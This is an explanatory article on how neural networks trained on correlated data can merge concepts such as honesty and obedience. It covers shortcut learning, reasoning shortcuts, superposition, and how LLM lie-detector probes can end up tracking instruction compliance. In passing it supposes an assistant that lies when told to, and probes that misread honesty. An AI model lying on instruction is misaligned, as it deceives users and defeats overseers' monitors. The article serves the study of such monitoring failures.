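# Do neural networks that exploit correlations in their data hide distinctions that matter for safe behaviour?

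## What does it mean for a network to hide a distinction?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. Its designers choose the examples and the learning procedure, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples. Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, are neural networks that learned from large amounts of text.

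In almost any dataset, some properties nearly always appear together. Most photographs of cows also show grass, and in the conversations used to train an AI assistant, most honest answers also do what the user asked. A network can often fit such data by relying on either property, and while the two occur together, its outputs don't show which one it uses. The difference becomes visible when one property appears without the other, as with a cow on a beach or an instruction to say something false. The distinctions that matter for safety are goal-relevant distinctions, which are differences between two situations that call for different behaviour if the system is to meet its intended goal. The distinction between honesty and obedience is an example, because an assistant that treats them as the same thing will behave well until someone tells it to lie.

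A network that "hides" such a distinction, in the loose sense of the word, need not be concealing anything. The distinction may be missing from the network, present but with no effect on what the network does, or present but missed by the researcher's measurement.

### Representations, directions and probes

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. These activations are the network's representation of the input. In a large language model the list has thousands of numbers, but suppose it has only two, and that English sentences produce activations near (1, 4) and French sentences near (5, 4). Activations then shift from English to French along the horizontal axis, so that axis is a direction for the concept "French". How far a sentence's activations lie along it, called their projection, measures how strongly the concept is present.

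The idea that concepts correspond to straight lines is a hypothesis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge it a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Many concepts fit the hypothesis, but there is substantial evidence that others take curved or more complicated forms.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict whether a concept is present. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to keep the network frozen and fit weights and a constant that turn one layer's activations into a prediction. In the example above, the probe only needs to check whether the first number exceeds 3.

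Probes usually produce a score, and researchers often grade them by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, two French and two English sentences form four French–English pairs. If a probe for French scores the French sentence higher in three of them, its AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A value of 0 means that the probe ranks every pair backwards, so its score does vary with the concept but has the wrong sign.

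Steering uses a direction to change behaviour. In the common method that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers take the average activations on examples that show a concept, subtract the average on examples that do not, and add the resulting vector to the activations while the model runs. For French the vector is (4, 0). Adding it moves an English sentence from (1, 4) to (5, 4), and if later layers use the first number to set the language of the reply, the model answers in French. If later layers don't use that number, adding the vector has no effect, even if the probe was accurate. When steering does change the behaviour, the reason can still be unclear, because the added vector can disturb several concepts at once.

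### Shortcuts and spurious correlations

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the modern account of how networks come to rely on the wrong property. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers controlled for location. It had learned the objects' location rather than their shape. *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version by the same researchers in The Gradient, adds that location and shape both solve the training task, so there is no reason to expect the network to prefer shape.

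Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training examples and on fresh examples from the same source, but fails when the data change in some systematic way that leaves the intended rule working. Rules that fit accidents of the training set are different, because they fail even on fresh examples from the same source. In the stars and moons example, at least three rules pass ordinary testing: shape, location, and a count of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Varying the sizes of the objects would reveal whether a network counts pixels, and moving them would reveal whether it relies on location. Further testing on the original pictures would not reveal either, however extensive it was.

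In one medical case, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia using how common it was there.

The link between the token and pneumonia is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. The core feature is the property the task is about, in this case the state of the lungs. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives the example of a photograph of a boat, where the boat is the core feature and the blue background is the spurious one. It also proves that a spurious correlation can improve predictions when the test data resemble the training data. A good score on such data is therefore no evidence that a network has avoided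 the shortcut, and may be partly due to it.

Papers define spurious features differently. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if, during training, it carries information about the right answer that the core feature lacks, but during deployment it carries none. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) considers a case where the core feature predicts the right answer for every training example, while the spurious feature does so for only most of them but is easier to learn. The 2026 definition would not count this easier feature as spurious, because it adds no information to the core feature, yet a network may still rely on it. Honesty and instruction-following fit this pattern, so the looser 2025 definition is more useful.

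Calling a correlation spurious also involves a judgement about what the task is. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) found that very few machine-learning papers define the term causally. Most judge a correlation by whether it is relevant to the task, generalises to unseen data, is one a human would use, or leads to harm. The correlation between honesty and obedience is spurious on two of these grounds, because it fails in new situations and that failure can lead to harm.

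### False statements, lies and deception

"Honest" also needs a definition, because people often confuse false statements, lies and deception. A false statement is one that doesn't match the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something one believes is false, intending that the person believe it. Deception is acting to mislead, which one can do with true statements or without saying anything.

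The encyclopedia's examples show that lying differs from saying something false and from misleading. George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. He is wrong, but he believes it, so he has not lied. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the comrade is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, so the prisoner has lied even though what he said is true. In the third example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is true, but she had a date with Valentino the night before, so she misleads John without lying.

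Philosophers dispute whether a lie requires the intention to deceive. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) start from the definition that an AI lies if it states something it believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires intention for deception, which must involve a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts in order to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false.

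Deciding whether a model has lied requires establishing what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, does this by asking the model a question three times under a neutral prompt and then asking about related details in two further prompts. If the answers disagree, the test does not count the model as having lied. This is a sensible precaution, but *Did you lie?* (2026) points out that several different states of belief can produce identical behaviour, which is one reason to look at activations as well as answers.

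These properties overlap heavily in ordinary data, so a network could confuse them in the same way as stars and locations. A detector that had learned to spot falsehood instead of lying would flag George and miss Sartre's prisoner. It would also miss Mary, as would even a perfect lie detector.

### An example with 1,000 answers

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 answers from a language model to build an honesty detector. An answer is honest if it states what the model believes.

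| | Follows instructions | Does not follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 490 | 10 |
| Not honest | 10 | 490 |

For two yes-or-no properties, the correlation is the product of the two matching cells minus the product of the two mixed cells, divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. Every total here is 500, so the correlation is (490 × 490 − 10 × 10) / (500 × 500) = 0.96.

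A detector that checks only whether an answer follows instructions, and labels it honest if it does, is right about 980 of the 1,000 answers, or 98%. A detector that detects honesty itself would score 100%, and the two would differ only on the 20 answers in the mixed cells. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* calls these "bias-conflicting" examples, which a learner can exploit to avoid the spurious feature. They are easy to miss because a test on 100 fresh answers from the same source would contain two of them on average, and about one such test in eight would contain none.

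Now suppose the same detector is used where the correlation is reversed, such as on a service whose users mostly ask for falsehoods. Of 1,000 answers, 490 are honest and break the instructions, 490 are dishonest and follow them, 10 are honest and follow them, and 10 are dishonest and break them. The detector is right only about the last two groups, which make up 2% of the answers. With 250 answers in every cell, it would score 50%. Both kinds of data are called decorrelated, which means that the normally linked properties vary independently or in opposite ways.

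Real detectors can fail this way. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that a probe can be nearly perfect on data like its training data but worse than chance on other data, and von Klinski and colleagues trace many such failures to probes that track instruction compliance. Without the 20 mixed answers, the correlation would be exactly 1, and nothing in the data would favour either detector. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) counts this case as spurious too.

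### Lost, unused or misread

We can't tell from the detector's failure what the language model that wrote the answers represents internally. The model might have no usable trace of the difference between honesty and obedience, or a clear one that the detector didn't use.

A distinction is lost when nobody can, in practice, recover it from the representation. In the two-number illustration, the network would represent both French and English sentences as (1, 4). *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a language model's representation of a sentence contains as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself, so in principle very little is ever lost. But information that only a second powerful network can extract is of little help to a monitor. If a distinction is lost in practice, a better probe won't find it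 and steering has nothing to strengthen. The remedy is to train the network differently, on examples where one property occurs without the other.

An unused distinction is recoverable but has no effect on behaviour. Some philosophers would not call this representation. Harding (2023), discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), requires, among other criteria, that the system use the information for its task. Machine-learning researchers commonly use the term more loosely, and describing this case requires that looser sense. An accurate probe cannot rule out that a distinction is unused because, as Barez and colleagues stress, a probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. One check is to delete the direction that encodes the distinction from the activations and see whether behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the model may still be using a second copy.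 When a distinction is present but unused, a developer can have a monitor read it directly, or try to train the model to act on it, which is a smaller job than creating the distinction.

A distinction is misread when it is present in the network, and perhaps in use, but the instrument misses it. The probe may have the wrong form. Suppose that English sentences sit at (3, 4), informal French at (1, 4) and formal French at (5, 4). No single cut-off separates French from English, so a linear probe fails where a probe with two cut-offs would succeed. *DirectProbe* (2021) warns that linear probes can fail in this way, and Barez and colleagues list "not encoded" among the conclusions that low probe accuracy cannot support. More flexible probes carry the opposite risk, because a complex enough probe can compute the property itself, which is then wrongly attributed to the network. A probe may also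 have the right form but the wrong training data. The detector built on the 1,000 answers, for example, followed a confounder, a property correlated with the one it was meant to measure. In either case, the instrument needs repair. Retraining the model would treat a fault it may not have, and trusting the 98% would leave the developer with an obedience detector labelled as an honesty detector.

A distinction is "blurred" when it is neither fully kept nor lost, as in many real cases. For example, a probe might reach an AUROC of 0.75 on decorrelated data, which is well above chance but far from reliable. A distinction can also be blurred by entanglement, where the directions of two concepts overlap. If honesty lies along (1, 0) and instruction-following along (0.8, 0.6), steering a model 5 units towards following instructions also raises its honesty reading by 4, even if its answers are no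 more honest.

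## When do training labels give a network no reason to tell two concepts apart?

In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 answers separated honesty from obedience, and a detector that confused the two got those 20 wrong. Some training tasks contain no such examples, however much data the developer collects. If two concepts always require the same output, merging them causes no errors for training to correct.

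*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a self-driving car. The car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian on the road, and may go otherwise. A neural network takes the camera image and outputs concepts, such as "red light" and "pedestrian", and a fixed traffic rule turns these into an action. Researchers call such systems neuro-symbolic. The training data include the correct action for each image, but no labels for the objects in it.

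Suppose the network outputs "red light" whenever the image shows a red light or a pedestrian, and never outputs "pedestrian". The rule then stops the car exactly when it should, even on a training set with every combination of lights and pedestrians. Now suppose developers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may drive through red lights in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the way. If a pedestrian steps into the road during an emergency, the network outputs "red light", and under the new rule the ambulance drives on.

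A network can merge red lights and pedestrians even when they are completely uncorrelated in the training images, because the correct action is the same for both. In the stars and moons case, by contrast, the shortcut depended on a correlation in the pictures. The distinction between red lights and pedestrians is goal-relevant for the ambulance, though it was not for the car.

In their survey of this problem, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) point out that the confusion is harmless if the only aim is to predict the right action under the original rule. It matters when someone reuses the concepts or relies on their names. An engineer who asks why the car stopped for a pedestrian will get the answer "red light". A formal check that the car always stops for pedestrians is also unreliable if it uses the network's own "pedestrian" output to detect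 them.

### The definition of a reasoning shortcut

Marconato and colleagues call this kind of solution a reasoning shortcut. Their 2023 definition uses the following symbols:

- X is the input, such as a camera image, and Y is the label, here the correct action.
- G is the true state of the concepts in the input, and C is the state that the network outputs.
- K is the fixed rule that connects concepts to labels, and D is the training set.
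- θ stands for the network's weights, and pθ(C | X) is the probability that the network gives to each concept state for a given input. The true probabilities are q(G | X).
- L(pθ, D, K) is the log-likelihood, which is the average over the training examples of the logarithm of the probability that the whole system gives to the correct label. It reaches its highest possible value, 0, when every correct label gets a probability of 1.

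A reasoning shortcut occurs when a system fits the training labels as well as possible, but with the wrong concepts. Formally, pθ(C | X) maximises L(pθ, D, K) over the weights θ but differs from q(G | X). Longer training doesn't remove the shortcut, because the fit is already the best available, and more examples of the same kind don't remove it either.

The definition of a reasoning shortcut is about the concepts the network outputs. The network's earlier layers may still respond differently to a person and a traffic light, so a shortcut does not prove that the distinction is lost in the sense of the previous section.

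### Counting the solutions that fit

The 2023 paper also proves a theorem that gives the number of ways to fit the labels perfectly. Let α be a map that assigns an output state α(g) to each true state g, and let A be the set of all such maps that the network can implement. Let β(c) be the action that the rule K gives for the concept state c, and let supp(G) be the set of true states that occur in training. The number of maps that fit perfectly is

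N = Σ over α in A of 1{ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in supp(G) }

The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The sum therefore counts the maps that lead to the correct action in every state that occurs in training. One of them is the intended map, which always outputs the true state, so N is at least 1, and any others are reasoning shortcuts.

Two yes-or-no concepts give four possible states. If all four occur in training, the network must output "neither" when the road is clear, because any other output would stop the car. For each of the three states that require stopping, it can output any of those three states. These choices are independent, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to map states to outputs that always give the correct decision to stop or go.

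| True state | Correct action | Possible outputs if all four states occur in training | Possible outputs if only "neither" and "both" occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | 1 | 1 |
| Red light only | Stop | 3 | 4 |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | 3 | 4 |
| Both | Stop | 3 | 3 |
| Number of maps | | 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 1 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 |

Of the 27 maps, one is intended and 26 are shortcuts. Some of the shortcuts are harmless even in the ambulance. A network that outputs "both" for a lone pedestrian is wrong about the light, but the ambulance still stops. In an emergency, the ambulance stops for pedestrians only if the output includes "pedestrian" in both of the states where one is present. Two of the three possible outputs include it in each of those states, so 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 maps are safe. With the other 15, the ambulance would drive on in at least one state with a pedestrian in the road.

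The last column of the table covers the case where red lights and pedestrians are perfectly correlated in training, appearing together or not at all. The labels then don't constrain the two states in which only one is present. Each of those states can have any of the four outputs, so the number of maps that fit the labels rises to 48. Only 27 of these maps lead to the correct action in all four states. The other 21 would make even the ordinary car drive past a lone red light or a lone pedestrian. A shortcut can therefore cause wrong actions under the original rule, whereas with data covering every state it does so only after the rule changes.

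The number of maps that fit the labels grows quickly with the size of the task. According to the 2026 survey, a label that fits M concept states multiplies the total by M to the power M, if the training data cover every state and the network can implement any map. If the label is whether three bits contain an odd or even number of 1s, each label fits four of the eight states, so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps. For a dataset of real driving scenes with 21 concepts, the 2023 paper's formula gives a number with about 900 digits.

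*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a program that counts shortcuts before training. The program considers a narrower class of maps, so its totals are smaller. For the three-bit task, it found 24 shortcuts when the data covered every combination and 192 when the data held a single example. A developer could use these counts to choose a less ambiguous version of a task.

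### What the count assumes and leaves out

The theorem formally assumes that each input determines its concept state and that each concept state has exactly one correct label. The first assumption fails if a parked van hides a pedestrian from the camera. The idealised setting also includes unlimited data and a list of concepts that matches the true ones. The counts of 27 and 48 further assume that the network can implement any map.

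The theorem covers only maps that give one definite output for each state. A network can also spread its probability over several outputs. For example, whenever a pedestrian is present, it could report a red light with certainty and give "pedestrian" any probability between 0 and 1. The car would still always stop, so there are infinitely many shortcuts of this kind.

Above all, the count is the number of solutions that fit, not the probability that training will reach any one of them. Although 26 of the 27 maps are wrong, a trained network does not necessarily have a 96% chance of being wrong, because its design and training procedure could favour the intended map or one that merges as many states as possible. Only experiments can show which they favour.

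### How often training reaches a shortcut

Marconato and colleagues began with the three-bit task and the addition of two handwritten digits. The training data for both tasks covered every combination of concepts. They trained models with three neuro-symbolic methods, DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, until they had 30 near-perfect models for each method and task. On the three-bit task, every model had learned a shortcut. On addition, the proportion of models that had learned one was 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for Semantic Loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks.

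The researchers then changed the networks to process each bit or digit separately, and the proportion fell to zero for all three methods on both tasks. The labels alone had allowed shortcuts, but the new design prevented them. In the addition task, for example, a network that must treat a digit the same way wherever it appears can interpret a pair of 3s labelled 6 in only one way, because two equal numbers that add up to 6 must both be 3.

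Separate processing was not enough when combinations were missing from the data. In another experiment, the training set had only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and no pair mixed an even digit with an odd one. The even pairs were 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. A network can get all four sums right while misreading every even digit, if it reads 0 as 1, 2 as 3, 8 as 7, and both 4 and 6 as 5. It then no longer distinguishes 4 from 6.

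The researchers scored the models with F1, which penalises missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The three methods scored between 85.1 and 99.3 on the sums, but no more than 0.3 on the digits. The best DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks models output only three of the ten digits.

These tasks are small and artificial. On real driving scenes, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for concepts. Part of the gap comes from the difficulty of the images, since adding concept labels in training raised the concept score only to 60.5. The difference of about 21 points between the two concept scores is what the network failed to learn from action labels alone. For some actions, the network gave the same output for every concept state that called for that action, as it would if it had merged them. However, these models don't strictly meet the definition of a reasoning shortcut,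 because an action score of 71.4 is far from a perfect fit.

A model's confidence may not show that it has confused two concepts. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) report in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* that leading neuro-symbolic models predict the wrong concepts with high confidence. A user who sees "red light" at 99% can't tell whether the model has detected a light or a person.

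Bortolotti and colleagues ran an experiment based on the ambulance story, using computer-generated traffic scenes. They trained five kinds of model under the ordinary traffic rule, then tested them under a rule that allows a vehicle to cross red lights in an emergency. One of the models was a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts and then computes its answer from them with a simple learned layer. It received concept labels for about 700 examples. Another used CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and their captions. The scores below are F1 scores from 0 to 1, averaged over ten runs.

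| Model | Actions, ordinary rule | Actions, ambulance rule | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Plain neural network | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| CLIP | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

All five did worse under the ambulance rule, as the theory predicts. The neuro-symbolic models give the clearest evidence, because their rule is a separate part that the researchers could replace while keeping the learned concepts. The plain network has no separate rule, so confused concepts may not be the only cause of its fall from 0.93 to 0.47. Its results also varied widely between runs.

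CLIP had the lowest concept score but also the smallest fall. The researchers could not read concepts directly from CLIP or the plain network, so they estimated them from activations, a method they warn can add noise. CLIP's low score may therefore understate the distinctions it represents.

These experiments show that networks often learn shortcuts when shortcuts are available. Bortolotti and colleagues chose tasks that they knew had shortcuts, so the results do not measure how common shortcuts are in general. The 2026 survey says that shortcuts occur naturally in neuro-symbolic benchmarks but that their frequency in real applications is difficult to gauge.

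### When each concept has its own label

One response is to label the concepts as well as the actions. If the training data mark red lights and pedestrians separately, a network that merges them will make errors on images that show one without the other. If the two always occur together, concept labels don't help, because they are identical on every image. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, studied what happens when concepts are correlated but don't always occur together.

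Researchers generated images that each showed two to four simple 3D shapes, and trained networks to report which of six shapes were present. Every image had a correct label for every shape. They then varied the correlation in the training images between two shapes, the torus (a ring) and the icosphere (a ball with flat faces), and tested the networks on images in which the shapes were uncorrelated. Accuracy on the torus stayed high at every correlation, but accuracy on the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9.

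When tori and icospheres always appeared together in training (a correlation of 1), the networks correctly identified the torus in 99.5% of test images and the icosphere in 43.1%. A network that reported an icosphere whenever it saw a torus would do about as well. The researchers suggest that the networks still learned to recognise the torus because its unusual shape makes it easier to learn. When cubes and spheres always appeared together, accuracy fell to 66.1% for cubes and 78.4% for spheres. When cubes always appeared with tori, accuracy fell to 44.0% for cubes and to 77.2% for cylinders, which were not in the correlated pair. The likely reason is that cubes and cylinders look similar, so the networks normally use some of the same features to recognise both, and here they never learned those features for cubes.

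The counting theorem does not explain the results just below a correlation of 1. At 0.9, some training images show one shape without the other, so a network that merges them does not fit the labels perfectly and the theorem would exclude it. The networks still partly relied on the torus. Training can therefore lead a network to merge two concepts even if this slightly worsens its fit to the labels. With less training data, accuracy on the icosphere fell at even lower correlations. Heidemann and colleagues attribute this partly to the smaller number of images that showed one shape alone, so the number of such images appears to matter as well as their share.

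Ordinary testing did not reveal the problem. A model trained on half the data, with a correlation of 0.89, appeared to recognise the icosphere well on test images with the same correlation. The researchers found the weakness only when they separated images containing both shapes or neither from images containing just one, or when they removed the icosphere from an image and checked whether the prediction changed.

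Tests on photographs gave similar evidence. When the researchers edited the bill out of a picture, a model trained to describe birds still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. It did so for two of these properties even when the whole head was missing. Across many pairs of bird properties, the model was less accurate on photographs that showed only one of the two, and the drop in accuracy was largest for the most strongly correlated pairs. These tests can't show exactly which cue the model used in place of the bill, since a photograph contains many correlated features besides the labelled ones.

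### Learned rules and larger models

In the self-driving example, the designers supply the traffic rule. Most neural networks have to learn the rule along with the concepts, which leaves more room for error. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the definition and the theorem to this case. Under the extended definition, a model can learn the right concepts under different names without error, as long as its rule accounts for the different names.

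Their example is a model that must tell whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs include two even digits, two odd digits, and an odd digit followed by an even one, but never an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can fit these data by replacing each even digit with 0 and each odd digit with 1, then subtracting the second number from the first. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gets 0 − 1 = −1, which is not a valid answer. Both the concepts and the rule are wrong, but their errors cancel out on the training data. In the two-concept driving task, letting the model learn the rule raises the number of perfect solutions from 27 to 216, of which 8 count as intended.

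There is little direct evidence on whether large pretrained models have reasoning shortcuts. The 2026 survey gives a reason to expect fewer of them. A model trained on a huge number of images and captions probably can't meet all the different demands of that data without separating basic concepts such as colour and shape. In effect, its training may already include the extra tasks and concept labels that researchers use to reduce shortcuts in smaller systems.

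The survey also cites contrary evidence. Debole and colleagues (2025) and Wüst and colleagues (2025) found that models that process both images and text can fail to identify some basic visual concepts. Stein and colleagues (2025) asked language models to name the concepts needed for a task and write a program that uses them. Some of the concepts did not match the input, yet the programs still reached high accuracy. Marconato and colleagues regard this as an analogue of reasoning shortcuts, though it does not come from an ambiguous fixed rule. They leave open whether large models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense. They expect that answering this question will require extending the theory, because it currently applies to systems with an identifiable concept layer and a rule applied to those concepts.

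## What happens to correlated concepts when a network is short of dimensions?

Merging red lights and pedestrians caused the self-driving network no errors in training, but merging honesty and obedience causes errors on the 20 mixed answers out of 1,000. A network with fewer dimensions than concepts may still merge honesty and obedience, because a dimension used to tell two similar concepts apart can't store anything else.

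### Superposition

A layer has as many dimensions as it has activations. If every concept needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer with 4,000 dimensions could hold at most 4,000 concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can hold more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. This is practical in high-dimensional spaces because they have room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other. The overlap causes interference, which means that a reading of one concept also picks up some of every other active concept whose direction overlaps with it.

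The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two concepts and one dimension. Let f₁ and f₂ be 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the single activation be h = f₁ − f₂. An activation of 1 then means that only the first concept is present, and −1 means that only the second is. A decoder can recover the first concept as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h), where the ReLU function turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged. The decoder fails only when both concepts are present, because h is then 0, just as it is when neither is present.

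If each concept independently appears in 5% of inputs, both appear together in only 0.25%. The nonlinear decoder then explains about 95% of the variance of each concept (R² ≈ 0.95), while the best linear decoder explains only 50%, however rare the concepts are. A researcher who relied on the linear R² would therefore underestimate how much information the activations contain about the concepts. The gap depends on the score used, because a linear probe that only has to rank inputs by the first concept has an AUROC of about 0.98 on the same activations.

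A network can represent two concepts as opposite directions if they rarely appear together. If they nearly always appear together, they cancel out, so the hidden activation h is nearly always 0 and the decoder detects neither. Correlated concepts therefore need a different arrangement.

Researchers usually study these arrangements with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the input from that list. Elhage and colleagues used the following one:

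x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of concept values and x′ is its reconstruction. The weight matrix W compresses x, its transpose Wᵀ expands the result, and b is a list of constants called biases. Each column of W is the direction of one concept. Training minimises the squared differences between x and x′, and the researchers can set how much each concept's errors count. A linear autoencoder has the same form without the ReLU.

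### Why a linear autoencoder drops the difference

The 1,000 answers show how a linear autoencoder merges two concepts. If we code honesty as +1 for an honest answer and −1 for a dishonest one, and instruction-following the same way, each concept has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.96. We can also write any pair of values as a shared component, (honesty + instructions)/√2, and a difference, (honesty − instructions)/√2.

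| Answer | Number | Honesty | Instructions | Shared component | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, follows instructions | 490 | +1 | +1 | +1.41 | 0 |
| Honest, breaks instructions | 10 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1.41 |
| Dishonest, follows instructions | 10 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Dishonest, breaks instructions | 490 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

The shared component has a squared value of 2 on 980 of the 1,000 answers, so its variance is 1.96. The difference has a squared value of 2 on the other 20, so its variance is 0.04. The two variances add up to 2, the total variance of the original concepts.

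Suppose a third concept, such as formality, is unrelated to the other two and has a variance of 0.5, and the autoencoder has only two dimensions. The best linear autoencoder keeps the components with the largest variance, as in principal component analysis (PCA). Here it keeps the shared component (variance 1.96) and formality (0.5) and drops the difference between honesty and instruction-following (0.04), so the average squared error is 0.04. Keeping honesty and instruction-following separate and dropping formality would raise the error to 0.5.

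Once the difference is gone, an honest answer that breaks instructions and a dishonest answer that follows them have the same representation, apart from their formality, because the shared component is 0 for both. No probe, however flexible, can distinguish them. The network still reconstructs both concepts perfectly on the 980 ordinary answers.

The autoencoder would keep the difference only if errors on it counted more than 0.5/0.04 = 12.5 times as much as errors on formality. Training does not apply such a weight merely because the difference matters for safety. Someone would have to build it into the training objective, because by default variance determines what the autoencoder keeps.

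For two concepts of variance 1 and correlation ρ, the difference has variance 1 − ρ. Formality has variance 0.5, so the autoencoder drops the difference whenever the correlation is above 0.5. It merges honesty and instruction-following completely here because they have equal variances and equal weights. If errors on honesty alone counted more, the shared component would tilt towards honesty, and the two kinds of mixed answer would no longer have identical representations.

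The damage also depends on where the network is used. On the service described earlier, where users mostly asked for falsehoods, 980 of the 1,000 answers were mixed. The difference has a variance of 1.96 there, so an autoencoder that discarded it would have 49 times its average training error.

### Orthogonal, side by side or merged

A ReLU gives a network more ways to arrange concepts. Elhage and colleagues tested ReLU networks on sets of concepts that were always active or inactive together, but whose strengths varied independently when active. The arrangement the networks learned depended on how many dimensions they had.

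With two correlated pairs in two dimensions, the networks put the two members of each pair at right angles, so that they didn't interfere. Similarly, with two correlated sets of ten concepts in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly orthogonal, and the overlap was between concepts from different sets. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, there was no room for this arrangement, so the networks arranged the six directions in a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. The members of a pair now interfered, but they usually raised each other's readings when both were active anyway.

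In the third outcome, correlated concepts merged. The researchers kept the three pairs and two dimensions, and varied how often the concepts were active. When each concept was active in up to about 5% of inputs, all six stayed separate. Between about 5% and 15%, one pair merged into its shared component, and between 15% and 20%, two pairs did. Above about 25%, all three pairs had merged, and above 50% the solution was the same as PCA.

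The concepts merged because more of them were active at once. When several are active together, their interference adds up and the ReLU can no longer filter it out, so the network does better by storing fewer components. A rise in correlation can't explain the merging, because the way the researchers generated the data implies that the correlation within each pair fell, from about 0.74 when the concepts were active 5% of the time to 0.60 when they were active 50% of the time.

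Merging can also be a training failure or a temporary stage of training. In one of the runs that should have produced a hexagon, a pair merged even though a better solution was available. In another experiment with two correlated sets of three concepts in three dimensions, the network first learned the PCA solution and later moved to a better one that used the ReLU.

Unlike honesty and obedience, the two concepts in each of these pairs were always active together, so the data had no equivalent of the 20 mixed answers. Merging a pair lost only the relative strengths of its concepts.

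### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

Real data have more complicated correlations. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions, and divided the text into passages of 20 lines or paragraphs. They represented each passage as a list of 10,000 ones and zeros showing which words appeared in it. They then trained the ReLU autoencoder on about 1.6 million passages, compressing each list to between a few hundred and 1,000 numbers. Because each concept is the presence of a word, they could check exactly what the network had kept.

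Earlier work had treated interference as noise for the ReLU to remove. Prieto and colleagues found that it can also be useful, and call this constructive interference. In the autoencoder, the reconstruction of word i before the ReLU is

|wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σ over j ≠ i of (wᵢ · wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ

where wᵢ is the direction of word i. The first term is the word's own signal, and the sum is the interference from other words. If the directions of "December" and "Christmas" point roughly the same way, their product wᵢ · wⱼ is positive, so the presence of "December" raises the reconstruction of "Christmas".

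When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed it as about 0.2 instead of the correct value of 1. In 81% of the test passages containing "Christmas", the other words brought the reconstruction closer to 1. The reconstruction of "Beatles" depended even more on context. The network barely reconstructed the word alone, but with the surrounding words, the R² for "Beatles" was above 0.5.

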